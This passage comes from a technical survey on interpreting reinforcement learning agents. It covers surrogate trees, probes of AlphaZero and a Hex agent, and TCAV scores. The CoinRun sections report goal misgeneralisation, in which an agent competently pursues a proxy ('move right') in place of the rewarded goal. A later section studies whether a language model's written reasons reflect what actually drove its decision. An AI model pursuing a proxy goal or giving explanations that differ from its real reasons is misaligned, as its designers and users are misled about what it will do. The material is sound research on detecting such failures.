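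Perfect agreement can also be uninformative. One agent in *ReShap*, trained on Ms. Pacman with a third algorithm, chose action 8 in all 173,506 recorded situations. The decision tree that copies it contains no questions and always outputs action 8, so it matches the agent every time. The researchers rightly discount this result.

In the two Atari games, a neural network, rather than people, supplied the concepts by compressing the screen into 16 numbers. Both works acknowledge that these numbers have no explicit meaning. *ReShap* uses a language model to put the tree's path into words. One such explanation is that the agent took action 7 because feature 13 was above its threshold and features 7 and 11 were below theirs. This accurately describes the tree, but it gives a reader no human concept and attributes the tree's thresholds to the agent. Lunar Lander is easier to read because its eight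 features are physical quantities that the game's designers defined, such as vertical speed and whether a leg touches the ground. In effect, the tree fires the main engine when the craft is falling and not rotating much. However, the printed trees show only the first three levels, while the scores are for the full trees.

*Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Concept-Based Policy Distillation* (Bekkemoen and Langseth, 2025) bases distillation on concepts. When people supply the concepts for such a method, the resulting copy of the agent is readable but may lack the property the agent responds to. Concepts found by an algorithm may fit the agent better, but someone still has to work out what they mean. A copy can have either problem even if its actions closely match the agent's.

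The user studies in the two Atari works don't fill this gap. Qian and Zhao gave 30 people a decision tree and asked which action it would choose, and *ReShap* did the same with 50. The correct answers came from the tree, so the studies tested whether people can follow a tree. (The questions in the later study also give values for features 2, 4 and 12, which are the ones in the earlier tree. The new tree begins with feature 13.)

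### Moving the coin

Two policies can agree completely for different reasons. Suppose a corridor has ten squares, with a coin on the last one. The agent starts on the first square and always goes right, while its surrogate follows the rule "go towards the coin". Both go right nine times, so they agree on all nine decisions, and on all 900 across a hundred such levels.

If the coin is moved to a ledge above the fourth square, the agent walks underneath it and on to the end. In the situations the agent passes through, the surrogate would go right on the first three squares, jump on the fourth, and turn back on each of the remaining five, so agreement falls to 3 out of 9, or 33%. But if only two levels in a hundred have a moved coin, the overall score is still (98 × 9 + 2 × 3) / 900, or 98.7%. A researcher who saw only that average would probably accept the surrogate.

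More data from the original levels would not help, and neither would DAgger, because both policies visit the same squares and make the same choices there. They act differently only on levels where the coin is somewhere else.

The example simplifies a well-known experiment. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which the player dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, but generally ignored the coin. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent remains competent in new conditions but pursues something other than what its designers rewarded.

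Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels made the agent much better at pursuing it. A change that small can alter what an agent learns but barely changes the agreement score in the corridor example.

"Move right" is only one description of what the agent learned. Langosco and colleagues point out that heading for a tall wall would produce much the same behaviour, though their further experiments favoured "move right". They also found that the agent's policy and value estimate had learned different proxies. The policy moved the agent right, while the value estimate depended on a location. A surrogate that copies actions would miss this difference, and an explanation built from the value estimate could give the wrong reason for the action.

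Later work reproduced the main result. *Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals* (2022) found the same failure, but also found that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level went on to find coins anywhere. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline that only moved and jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50%, so most of the agent's successes could have come from running into the coin on the way. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024) examined the internal state of CoinRun agents and concluded that it did not seem to represent the coin at all. If so, "it goes towards the coin" explains the agent's behavior with a concept that its network doesn't have.

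### Whether anyone can recover what an agent intended

A surrogate shows which features go with an action, but someone asking why the agent acted may want to know what it was trying to bring about. Yau and colleagues define an agent's intention as the future states it implicitly expects after an action and uses to estimate the action's value. They argue that no method applied after ordinary training can recover this intention.

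Yau and colleagues state a theorem that such an explanation is impossible whenever a task has more than one optimal policy. Their proof is the small example described earlier, in which two routes have the same value. It assumes an agent that stores its values in a table, moves that always have the same result, and no discount for later rewards. They conclude that one also can't learn to predict an agent's expectations from other agents with similar values.

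The example supports a weaker claim than the theorem. Someone with the whole table and the rules of the task could follow the best-valued actions and work out that if the agent goes up, it then takes the final choice worth 2. They would only need to watch the agent to learn which of the tied actions it takes at the start.

A better argument for their conclusion is that a value combines different outcomes into one number. Suppose that a win at blackjack earns 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1. An agent that values sticking with its hand at 0.2 may expect to win 60% of the time and lose 40%, or to win 20% of the time and draw the rest. In both cases, the agent sticks if the alternatives are worth less than 0.2. A surrogate learns only from that choice, so it can't be used to determine which outcomes the agent expects.

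None of this rules out reading an agent's activations. Yau and colleagues say that they do not try to understand the computations that lead to a value, and the agent in their proof is a table, which has no activations. A neural network might represent the outcomes it expects in its middle layers and discard them only when it computes the final value. Experiments are needed to find out whether a particular network does this.

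Their remedy, the record of expected visits that the system keeps during training, is a "belief map", H. It has an entry for each action a in each state s. Whenever the agent updates a value, the system updates the map in the same way:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α · (1[s, a] + γ · H(s′, a*) − H(s, a))

α sets the size of the step, 1[s, a] counts the current visit, γ discounts later visits, s′ is the next state and a* is the action that the agent values most there. This is the standard rule for learning values, with visits in place of rewards. In the blackjack example, the map would show 0.6 expected wins and 0.4 expected losses, whereas the value is only 0.2. In a game where a taxi collects a passenger, the maps for the two best actions showed two different but equally good routes.

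The method has to run during training, so it cannot explain an agent that has already been trained, and it works best on small tasks. For larger tasks, Yau and colleagues suggest recording expected concepts instead of expected states. In chess, the record could then show that a move is expected to lead to pinning a knight later. One could check such a record against the program's values only if the concepts were enough to determine the reward.

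### When a good prediction is enough

Many people who ask for an explanation only want to know what the agent will do. Someone who works beside a warehouse robot needs to know whether it will stop, but can leave its reasons to the engineers. For that person, a surrogate that has matched the robot's actions in thousands of similar situations is useful evidence of what the robot will do, particularly if those situations include ones where stopping matters.

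Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, judge explanations partly by this standard. They train extra models alongside the agent, one for each source of reward, to estimate how strongly that source bears on each situation. If a user asks why a robot didn't take the shorter route, the answer might be that the shorter route passes close to some stairs. People who saw these explanations predicted the agent's actions better than people who saw other standard types. But each model's estimates are based on the next action that leads most strongly to its own source of reward, even if the agent would act differently. The models can therefore show that stairs are close without showing that the stairs changed the agent's route.

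If a company replaces the network with the surrogate decision tree, the tree's tests are the real reasons for the actions, because they now produce them, much as concepts do in an agent built with a concept bottleneck. How well the tree does the job then matters more than how closely it agrees with the old agent.

The argument from prediction is weakest when conditions change, as when the coin moves. High agreement between the copy and the agent supports predictions about situations like the tested ones, but it doesn't show which of the reasons that would have led to the same actions is the right one. Predicting the agent's actions in other situations requires knowing that reason.

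A better test compares the surrogate and the agent where the candidate reasons lead to different actions. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls such cases "distinguishing levels" and reports results on them separately. It also checks that agents with low scores on these levels are competently pursuing the proxy, since a confused agent would score badly too. In a game where keys open chests, no distinguishing level has more than three chests within reach, so an agent carrying more than three keys is probably collecting them for their own sake. Researchers have also designed tests of this kind for the board game Hex. Such tests can rule out a proxy without examining the network's internals, but only if someone has already thought of that proxy. Langosco and colleagues could separate "move right" from "move to the wall" because they had thought of the wall as a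 possible goal.

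## Reading human concepts from an agent's activations

A probe may detect differences between agents that a surrogate misses, because two agents that make the same moves for different reasons can differ in their activations. The standard example is McGrath and colleagues' 2021 study of DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero. AlphaZero learned only by playing against itself, so any human chess concepts in its activations could not have come from copying people.

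AlphaZero chooses moves with a neural network and Monte Carlo tree search, which uses the network to evaluate possible future positions. McGrath and colleagues examined only the network. It has 20 blocks of layers, followed by a policy head and a value head. Each block outputs 16,384 activations.

### How the AlphaZero probes worked

Many of the concepts came from Stockfish 8, a chess engine released in 2016. Its programmers wrote formulas that score a position on features such as king safety, mobility and threats, and combine these scores into a total. McGrath and colleagues added 116 concepts, including forks, pins and details of pawn structure. A computer can calculate all of the concepts from the board, so nobody had to label positions by hand.

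The study had five steps:

1. The researchers took positions from 100,000 recorded human games and calculated the concepts' values in them.
2. They ran the positions through the network and recorded the activations after every block.
3. For each concept and block, they fitted a linear probe on up to 100,000 positions.
4. They scored the probe on new positions, 30,000 of them for numerical concepts.
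5. They repeated this with copies of the network saved at different points in its training.

To fit a probe for a numerical concept, they looked for the weights w and constant b that minimise

(1/N) · Σ (w · z + b − c)² + λ · (Σ|wᵢ| + |b|)

where z stands for the activations in a position, c for the concept's value there and N for the number of positions. The first part is the average squared error. The second part adds a cost for large weights, which drives most of them to zero, so the probe has to make its prediction from a small share of the activations. Without that cost, a probe with 16,384 weights could fit chance patterns in the training positions.

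The score for a numerical concept is

r² = 1 − Σ(c − prediction)² / Σ(c − average c)²

A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always predicts the average scores 0. A probe that scores 0.75 has a quarter of the total squared error of one that always predicts the average. For yes-or-no concepts, the researchers rescaled accuracy so that guessing also scores 0.

A high score alone does not show that the network has computed anything, because the board already determines every concept. The network can only rearrange the information in the board or lose some of it. McGrath and colleagues compare this to an encrypted image, which contains the same information as the original but is much harder to read. They therefore also fitted probes to the network's raw input. If a concept is much easier to predict from block 10 than from the input, the network has done some of the computation.

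As another control, they fitted probes to random numbers instead of concepts. This is a weak test if each position gets its own random number, since no probe could predict the numbers for new positions. The control would detect a probe that had memorised its training set, but not one that predicted the concept from something correlated with it.

### Concepts that appear, fade or stay hidden

Probes could predict Stockfish's total score surprisingly well. Their accuracy score was very low early in training and began to rise after 16,000 steps. By step 64,000 of a million, it had passed 0.75 for probes trained on activations after ten blocks. Scores for many other concepts began to rise at around 32,000 steps, when the network's choice of opening moves was also changing quickly. A second training run gave similar results. The researchers used the same human games throughout, so the changes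 must have come from the network and not from the positions.

Not every concept followed this course:

| Pattern across the blocks | Example | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises with depth | Whether the opponent threatens checkmate | The network works out possible moves block by block |
| Peaks early, then falls sharply | Stockfish's score for threats | Later blocks use the information and discard it, or encode it in a form that a linear probe cannot read |
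| Low everywhere | The number of pawns on the same colour of square as a bishop | The network lacks the concept, or spreads it over too many activations |
| High everywhere, even from the raw input | How many pieces a player has | A probe can count pieces without the network's help |

McGrath and colleagues think the fading concepts are probably intermediate results that later blocks use but the two heads do not. If so, a researcher who probed only the last block would miss concepts that contributed to the move. But a concept could also fade because no later part of the network used it.

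A low score is just as ambiguous, because a probe can miss information that the network has. Suppose a group of activations marks the square of any queen that can be captured. A sparse probe may put its few weights on the squares where queens are most often in danger and miss the rest. Other researchers have found the same problem with linear probes generally. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes information that is present from information that is linearly decodable, and cites work in which a non-linear probe recovered the grammar of sentences more accurately than linear ones.

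### Where the network and the label disagree

McGrath and colleagues also looked at the 0.05% of test positions (about 15) where the probe for Stockfish's total score at block 10 made its largest errors. In 12 of them, the probe's prediction was more favourable to White than Stockfish's score, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen.

The two programs search differently, which probably explains the pattern. Stockfish extends its search while pieces are being exchanged, so its scoring formula can ignore a queen that is about to be captured. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to account for the coming capture. McGrath and colleagues call this a "difference of opinion" between the network and the label.

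An explanation based on this probe would therefore be slightly wrong about AlphaZero. The network seems to represent something close to Stockfish's score, adjusted for queens in danger. The discrepancy barely lowers the r² because it appears in so few positions. McGrath and colleagues found it in the first case they tried, but they expect such cases to be exceptions and most errors to be simple failures of the probe.

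McGrath and colleagues accept that AlphaZero may contain a confounder that correlates with the human concept, rather than the concept itself, and that a probe cannot tell the two apart. Testing on new positions doesn't help if the correlation holds in every available position.

Placing a target beside a wall would reveal that the Sokoban agent is avoiding walls, but chess concepts are harder to vary separately. Suppose a queen is under attack and also shields its king from check. Moving the queen to safety would make "the queen can be captured" false but "the king is in check" true. Researchers can instead change the activations directly, though McGrath and colleagues note that this risks creating activations that never occur in play.

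### Predicting AlphaZero's evaluation from concepts

To relate concepts to the network's output, McGrath and colleagues predicted the value head's estimate of the game's outcome from a list of concept values:

predicted value = tanh(w · c + b)

Here c is the list of concept values in a position, and tanh maps the result to between −1 and 1. They fitted new weights for each saved copy of the network. When the list contained only differences in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, the weights approached the piece values that beginners learn and settled there after 128,000 steps. With six of Stockfish's broader concepts, material gained weight first, at 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility followed from 32,000 steps.

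McGrath and colleagues describe the concepts as "used" from those points on, but the method cannot establish that. The concept values come from Stockfish's formulas, not AlphaZero's activations, so the fitted equation is a surrogate for the value head and can give weight to a concept that only correlates with what the value head uses. The equation also leaves out the policy head, which proposes the moves.

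Before seeing the other results, the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, one of the study's authors, compared games between successive versions of the network. He thought the versions at 16,000 and 32,000 steps differed in how they handled material, and those at 32,000 and 64,000 in how they handled king safety. His judgement makes it more likely that the concepts describe how AlphaZero's play changed, but an expert watching games can also be misled by a proxy.

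*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) applies Stockfish 8's concepts to moves in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program similar to AlphaZero. The paper reads off which moves each layer favours and calculates how much those moves would change each concept's value on average. A layer whose favoured moves tend to increase mobility, for instance, gets a high mobility score. This method is closer to the decision than a probe is, but a move can increase mobility without the network having chosen it for that reason.

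One system also uses probes to explain individual chess moves. It ranks 21 concepts that the probes detect in Leela's network, and a language model writes a commentary from the top five. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) turned such commentaries into short programs that check a board for the stated features, and scored how well they generalised. The probe-based system scored 0.051, compared with 0.031 for a simple baseline and 0.296 for the paper's own method. For a knight move in a 1980 game, the probe-based commentary mentioned a centralised knight, while the new method combined material, king safety and attacking pressure. The scoring may favour explanations designed to become programs. Even so, a commentary can correctly describe a feature that is decodable from the network but is not much of a reason for the move.

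### Hex boards that require the concept

Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, combined probes with tests of play to study an AlphaZero agent for Hex. In Hex, two players take turns filling cells, and the first to connect their two edges of the board wins. Players learn patterns such as the bridge, which is two pieces with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one of the empty cells, the player fills the other to complete the connection.

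The researchers generated 2,500 boards for each of nine patterns. Boards without the pattern had the same pieces, but the pattern's own pieces were scattered so that a probe could not succeed by counting pieces. As a control, the researchers also shuffled the contents of the cells in a random but consistent way, and trained separate probes on the agent's activations for these scrambled boards. A scrambled board contains the same information as the original, but its patterns no longer mean anything in Hex. Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on real boards minus its counterpart's accuracy on scrambled ones. If these are 95% and 70%, selectivity is 25 points.

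Raw accuracy would have been misleading for two of the patterns, both "ladders" along the edge of the board. Probes detected them easily, but selectivity was low, perhaps because they can be placed in few ways. Selectivity was high for patterns that could decide the game at once, and the probes for them did best in the network's final layers. When the same patterns mattered only later in the game, selectivity was slightly lower and the probes did best in the middle layers.

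To test the agent's play, the researchers built 100 boards per pattern on which the agent wins if it applies the pattern and loses if it doesn't. On a bridge board, the opponent attacks the bridge, and the agent has to reply in the other empty cell. By the end of training, the agent could win with all the useful patterns. It did worse with "dead" cells, which cannot affect the result no matter who fills them. A good player avoids these cells, but the agent still wasted moves on them in 25% of the tests, and the probes were less selective for them too. A wasted move doesn't hurt the agent if it wins anyway, so a concept that is useful to people may matter little to the agent.

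These tests connect concepts to behaviour more directly than the chess study did, but Lovering and colleagues point out that an agent could pass them without recognising a bridge. On every winning board, the opponent is about to complete a chain, so an agent that simply blocks such chains would make the right move. However, results differed somewhat between patterns, which suggests that the specific pattern has some effect.

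The agent's play also improved before the probe scores did. The search found the winning replies first, and the network then learned to imitate the search. So for part of its training, the agent could act on a pattern that the probes could not yet decode from its network. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test for a causal link. They did not show, for example, that the agent misplays a bridge on the boards where its network fails to represent one.

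### What research on language models adds

The scrambled boards adapt a control that Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced for language in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They probed the language model ELMo for parts of speech, such as noun and verb. For the control, they gave each word a random tag and kept it the same in every sentence, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. These tags are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can only memorise them.

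| Probe | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes predict grammar equally well, but the neural network can learn almost any labelling, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second. The AlphaZero study compares blocks without this kind of correction, so its small differences between blocks may mean little, though its sharp rises and falls are more likely to be meaningful.

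Selectivity can be misleading because a model's activations also identify the word, which helps a probe memorise its random tag. Hewitt and Liang assume that success on random tags comes from the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that prompts the language model for the answer instead of training a separate classifier on its activations. The method scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests suggested the opposite.

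Neither control tests whether the model needs the information. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe for tense was still 82.8% accurate on one such model, compared with 82.9% on a model trained on the same amount of ordinary data and 50% by chance. Much of this information came from the models' initial word representations. But when the researchers started from random ones, probes still did better than chance, and just as well whether or not tense could have helped.

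They also built an artificial task in which only the first letters of two strings mattered, and inserted the letter "c" into half the strings at random. Probes detected the "c" well above chance, but did less well on smaller networks, which may have less room for irrelevant information.

AlphaZero's network is large enough to carry information it doesn't use, and its design makes this likely. Each block adds to a copy of its input, so information can pass through many blocks whether or not anything uses it. Ravichander and colleagues conclude that a probe's failure to find a concept can be more meaningful than its success. This holds best for simple concepts, since a linear probe can miss a concept that the network encodes in a complicated way.

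### Probing in 2026

Researchers still use probes and control tasks, but they now often check whether a probe detects what the model's output depends on. *Decodability is Not Causality* did this for a probe that detects whether a language model treats a statement as true. It broke the activations into thousands of simpler features. Of the 100 features most aligned with the probe, 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. That is far more than the 0.6 expected by chance, so the probe picked up part of what the model uses, along with much that it doesn't.

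Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, found an even sharper separation between the features behind a toxicity probe's score and those behind the model's next word. Removing features that contributed only to the probe's score cut the score by more than half and never changed the next word. Removing features that contributed only to the next word changed the word every time and hardly moved the score. The separation was weaker for truthfulness. It may also be weaker in an agent trained on a single game, because a language model uses its input for many things besides choosing the next word.

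A more accurate probe can even be a worse guide to what the network uses. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain why by splitting the activations into directions that vary independently. In a probe with a penalty λ on squared weights, fitted to n examples, the weight on each direction is

weight = covariance with the concept / (variance + λ/n)

Suppose one direction has a variance of 100 and a covariance of 5 with the concept, while a second has a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001. Without a penalty, their weights are 0.05 and 10, so the second, nearly constant direction dominates the probe's weight vector. With λ/n = 1, the second weight drops to 0.001, while the first stays at about 0.05.

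In a language model that predicted people's birth years, the unpenalised probe had about a quarter of the penalised probe's error. But swapping activations between people along the unpenalised probe's direction had no useful effect on the model's answer, while the same swap along the penalised probe's direction roughly halved the error. Emneby and colleagues therefore recommend using such interventions to set the penalty. McGrath and colleagues also penalised weights, in a different way, but they chose the penalty's strength by how well the probe predicted the concept.

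A network may begin learning a concept before its probe scores rise sharply. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) followed 12 linguistic concepts through the training of two language models. They measured how strongly the training objective depended on each concept's directions in the activations. This dependence peaked before the steepest rise in probe scores for 11 of the 12 concepts in one model and 9 of the 12 in the other. For AlphaZero, the rise in probe scores at 32,000 steps shows when concepts became easier to decode, but training may have begun to shape them earlier.

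Controls have also become more specific. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether copying an internal state from one run of a language model into another would succeed. States from early in the model's reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position. The researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. The real probes did better than the controls in all 50 cases. A similar control for the Sokoban agent would shuffle the label "stuck" among boxes that touch a wall. If the real probe did no better than the control, it was probably detecting walls. As with the moved coin, researchers have to think of the confounder before they can test for it.

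### Probing an agent that writes down its reasons

Language models can also be reinforcement learning agents, and those that write out their reasoning create a further problem for probes. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) studied a model that follows a group conversation and writes out its reasoning before deciding whether to speak or stay silent. They tested the original model and two versions trained further by reinforcement learning. One earned reward for correct decisions, and the other got a bonus if its decision changed when they cut its reasoning short.

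Probes could barely predict the original model's decision before it began to reason. They scored 0.66, compared with 0.5 for guessing and 0.63 for a classifier given only the conversation. The probe score was still below 0.7 three quarters of the way through the reasoning, but reached 0.98 at the end. Mendi and Bent take this as a sign that the decision forms during the reasoning. By the end, however, the activations also reflect the text the model has just written. If the model has already written that the assistant should stay silent, a probe may only be detecting that statement.

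Mendi and Bent examined this problem in the reasons that models gave for speaking. The dataset assigns each conversation one of five reasons for speaking, such as a factual error that needs correcting. They trained probes on cases where the model's written reason matched the dataset's, then applied the probes to the 80 to 90 cases per model where the two reasons differed.

| Model | Before reasoning: probe matches dataset's reason / written reason | After reasoning: probe matches dataset's reason / written reason |
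|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.8% / 25.8% | 20.2% / 40.4% |
| Rewarded for correct decisions | 20.2% / 51.2% | 14.3% / 51.2% |
| Rewarded with the extra bonus | 36.6% / 29.3% | 19.5% / 39.0% |

In both the original model and the one with the bonus, a probe applied after the reasoning matched the written reason about twice as often as the dataset's reason. Before the reasoning, it matched the written reason less often than the dataset's. Someone who probed only at the end might conclude that the model's explanation reflects an internal reason, but Mendi and Bent point out that the probe may only be recovering the explanation. Probing earlier avoids this problem, but the model may not yet have formed a reason for the probe to decode.

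They write that the match with the written reason largely disappears before reasoning in all three models, but they report a match of 51.2% both before and after reasoning for the model rewarded only for correct decisions. Copied text cannot explain the figure before reasoning, though neither result for that model is statistically significant. The labels are also unreliable. Another language model sorted the written reasons into the five types, and two people who sorted 120 of them agreed on only 38.3%.

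Reinforcement learning made the written reasons more accurate about the conversations. They matched the dataset's reason in 37.8% of cases for the original model, and in 42.5% and 47.4% for the two trained versions. But a reason can fit the conversation better without having more influence on the decision. To measure that influence in the original model, Mendi and Bent changed the text of its reasoning. Replacing the text with neutral filler changed 40.3% of decisions, and keeping only the first half changed 27.7%. The written reasoning therefore affects the decision, though much of the effect came from disrupting the usual format.

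## Measuring how sensitive an agent's output is to a concept

A probe can find a concept in an agent's activations even if the agent's output does not depend on that concept. Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) is meant to measure this dependence. It calculates whether the output would rise if the activations moved slightly in the direction that marks the concept. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method for image classifiers. Its usual example is testing whether a network's score for "zebra" depends on stripes.

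### From a direction to a score

The method has five steps:

1. The researcher collects examples of the concept, such as striped objects, and a set of random examples. Kim and colleagues managed with as few as 30 images of a concept.
2. The network processes both sets, and the researcher records the activations in one layer.
3. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector (CAV), v, is the direction at right angles to the boundary, pointing towards the concept's examples.
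4. For each zebra image x, the researcher calculates the derivative of the zebra score along v.
5. The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which this derivative is positive.

In symbols,

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

TCAV = (number of inputs with S(x) > 0) / (number of inputs)

where f(x) stands for the layer's activations and h for the part of the network that turns them into the output. The gradient ∇h lists how fast the output rises with each activation.

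For an agent, an action takes the place of the class. Suppose a layer of the Sokoban agent has only two activations, and the CAV for "the box would get stuck" is (0.6, 0.8). In one state, the gradient of the agent's preference for walking round the box is (0.5, 0.2), so the derivative is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.46. In another state, the gradient is (0.2, −0.5), and the derivative is −0.28. If the derivative is positive in 73 of 100 states in which the agent walked round the box, the TCAV score is 0.73.

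Any two sets of examples produce a CAV, even two random sets, so a meaningless vector could also score 0.73. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with new random examples, typically 500 times, and test whether the average score differs from 0.5. Researchers also compare the result with the scores of vectors fitted to random sets. If those scores range from 0.2 to 0.8, a score of 0.73 is weak evidence that the output is sensitive to the concept.

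The score uses only the signs of the derivatives, so the 73 positive ones could be tiny and the 27 negative ones large. Another problem is that an agent chooses by comparing actions, so a concept that raises the preference for every action equally would score 1 for each of them without affecting the choice. Using the derivative of the difference between two actions' preferences would avoid this second problem.

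One advantage of TCAV over a probe is that the derivative is zero if the output does not depend on the direction v, even when a probe can easily decode the concept. But this helps only if v represents the concept and nothing else. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a CAV for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, perhaps because the example photographs showed people in suits. They present this sorting as a way to uncover bias in the examples, but the result also means that a network sensitive to pinstripes could appear sensitive to the concept "CEO".

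### Scores for robots and driving policies

Many robots output continuous numbers, such as a steering angle, instead of choosing from a fixed set of actions. *Trustworthy Conceptual Explanations for Neural Networks in Robot Decision-Making* (Sagar, Taparia and colleagues, 2024) extends TCAV to these systems with a method called BaTCAVe. The user specifies a range of outputs to explain, such as steering angles above 2. BaTCAVe estimates a probability distribution over the vectors that could separate the concept's examples from other examples, draws many vectors from it, and reports the mean and standard deviation of their scores.

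Sagar and colleagues advise users to distrust a score if the vectors cannot separate new examples, and to treat it as imprecise if the vectors separate them but the scores vary widely. They call an explanation "highly trustworthy" if the vectors separate the examples well and the scores vary little. That label is too strong, because low uncertainty shows only that the examples produce a consistent direction. If every example of a dark surface is also an example of road, the method can report low uncertainty for a direction that encodes both.

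Of the systems Sagar and colleagues tested, only a simulated car that steers from camera images learned by reinforcement learning. When the car steered back after pointing off the road, the score for "black shades", which correlate with the road, rose. They conclude that the car recovered by focusing on the road. However, black scored only 3% to 5% higher than green, and they did not recolour the road to see whether the steering changed.

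The method was less reliable for small objects. Random images scored nearly twice as high as images of the orange cones beside the track. Distant cones cover only a few pixels, so their examples are hard to distinguish from random images. A low score for cones is therefore poor evidence that the car ignores them, which matters because cones may be what an engineer is worried about.

The researchers did check one score against behaviour, but for an obstacle detector rather than a reinforcement learning agent. They had trained the detector on labelled photographs to recognise an orange box, and many of the 20 engineering students they surveyed guessed that it had learned the colour orange. BaTCAVe suggested that it had learned darkness instead. When the researchers gradually changed the box's brightness, the detector's confidence changed too, which supports BaTCAVe's explanation.

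They also scored robot-arm controllers that had learned by copying demonstrations. In the cube-lifting task, the concept "object" (the sensor data about the cube) scored 0.98 ± 0.10, while the gripper's opening scored 0.39 ± 0.48. More than half of the 81 scores for the arm have standard deviations of 0.48 or more. The maximum standard deviation for values between 0 and 1 is about 0.5, so the positive and negative results nearly balanced in these cases, and one printed standard deviation, 0.73, must be an error.

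More examples may not settle such cases. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) explain in *α-TCAV* that extra examples stabilize the CAV but not necessarily the score. If a concept has no effect in some state, the estimated derivative fluctuates around zero. More data shrinks the fluctuations, but the derivative is still as likely to be positive as negative, and TCAV counts only the sign. Because all states share one CAV, many of their signs can flip together.

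Schnoor and colleagues replace each all-or-nothing vote with a graded one:

vote = Φ(S(x) / τ(x))

where τ(x) is the standard error of the derivative and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. A derivative of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.1 counts as a full vote in TCAV but as only 0.58 here. A derivative of 0.3 with the same error counts as 0.999. Under their statistical assumptions, the vote is the probability that the true derivative along the concept's direction is positive.

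In tests on bird photographs, the graded scores varied less between samples than the standard ones. But the graded scores measure sensitivity to whatever the vector encodes, and Schnoor and colleagues warn that smoothing cannot remove confounding from the vector. An attribute in their photographs was more common in some species than in others, so its vector could partly encode species. When Schnoor's team weighted each species equally, the share of positive derivatives sometimes changed considerably.

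Lee, Sandoval and Cruz (2025), in *Human Decision-Making Concepts with Goal-Oriented Reasoning for Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, combined TCAV with reward decomposition, which splits an agent's reward into named parts before training. As Milani and colleagues describe it, the agent's estimate of an action's value then splits in the same way:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

where Q(s, a) is the value of action a in state s and Q_c is the share from reward type c. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) gives the example of a driving agent with separate rewards for safety and speed. Suppose it values braking at 5 for safety and 1 for speed, and overtaking at 2 and 3. It brakes, because 6 is more than 5, and the safety part made the difference. These numbers are part of the agent's own decision, since training builds the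 split into it. They do not tell a user what made braking safer, and a concept such as "car ahead" might fill that gap.

Lee and colleagues trained agents to represent different human concepts and goal priorities in a simulated movement-prediction task, and report that they could confidently tell the concepts apart between agents. This partly checks the method against a known answer, because the researchers created the differences themselves. But a score can distinguish two agents without showing why either took a particular action, since a concept that correlates with an agent's goal would also distinguish them.

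### Concepts that a network never learned

A stricter test is to score a concept that the network cannot have learned to use. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *ICON decomposition*, using a network that classifies photographs of skin lesions. They removed every photograph with a visible microscope lens from the training data, so the network could not learn to associate a lens with any diagnosis. They then inserted artificial lenses into some of the melanoma photographs in the test set and measured the importance of the concept "microscope".

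Linear probes and CAVs both gave the lens importance. The test covered 18 variables, nine artefacts and nine diagnoses, and the researchers converted each method's scores into shares of a total, so an equal split would give each variable under 6%. As they inserted lenses into more of the melanoma photographs, the correlation between lens and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94, and the probe's share for the lens rose to as much as 12%. The network did not change, so only the test photographs can explain the rise. The CAV scores stayed high but fluctuated.

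A second test used an artificial timestamp, which appeared in no training photographs. One type of CAV gave it about 9%. The standard type gave it anywhere from 0.5% to 11%, depending on small changes in how often the timestamp appeared alongside the lens.

CAVs fail here even though they measure the output's sensitivity, as the wall-avoiding Sokoban agent illustrates. Suppose one activation encodes "against a wall" and another encodes "stuck", and only the first affects the agent's preference for walking round, so the gradient is (2, 0). Boxes against walls are usually stuck, so a CAV fitted to examples of stuck boxes might be (0.8, 0.6). The derivative along the CAV is then 2 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 1.6. If the derivative is positive in every state, "stuck" gets a perfect score of 1 although the agent doesn't use it.

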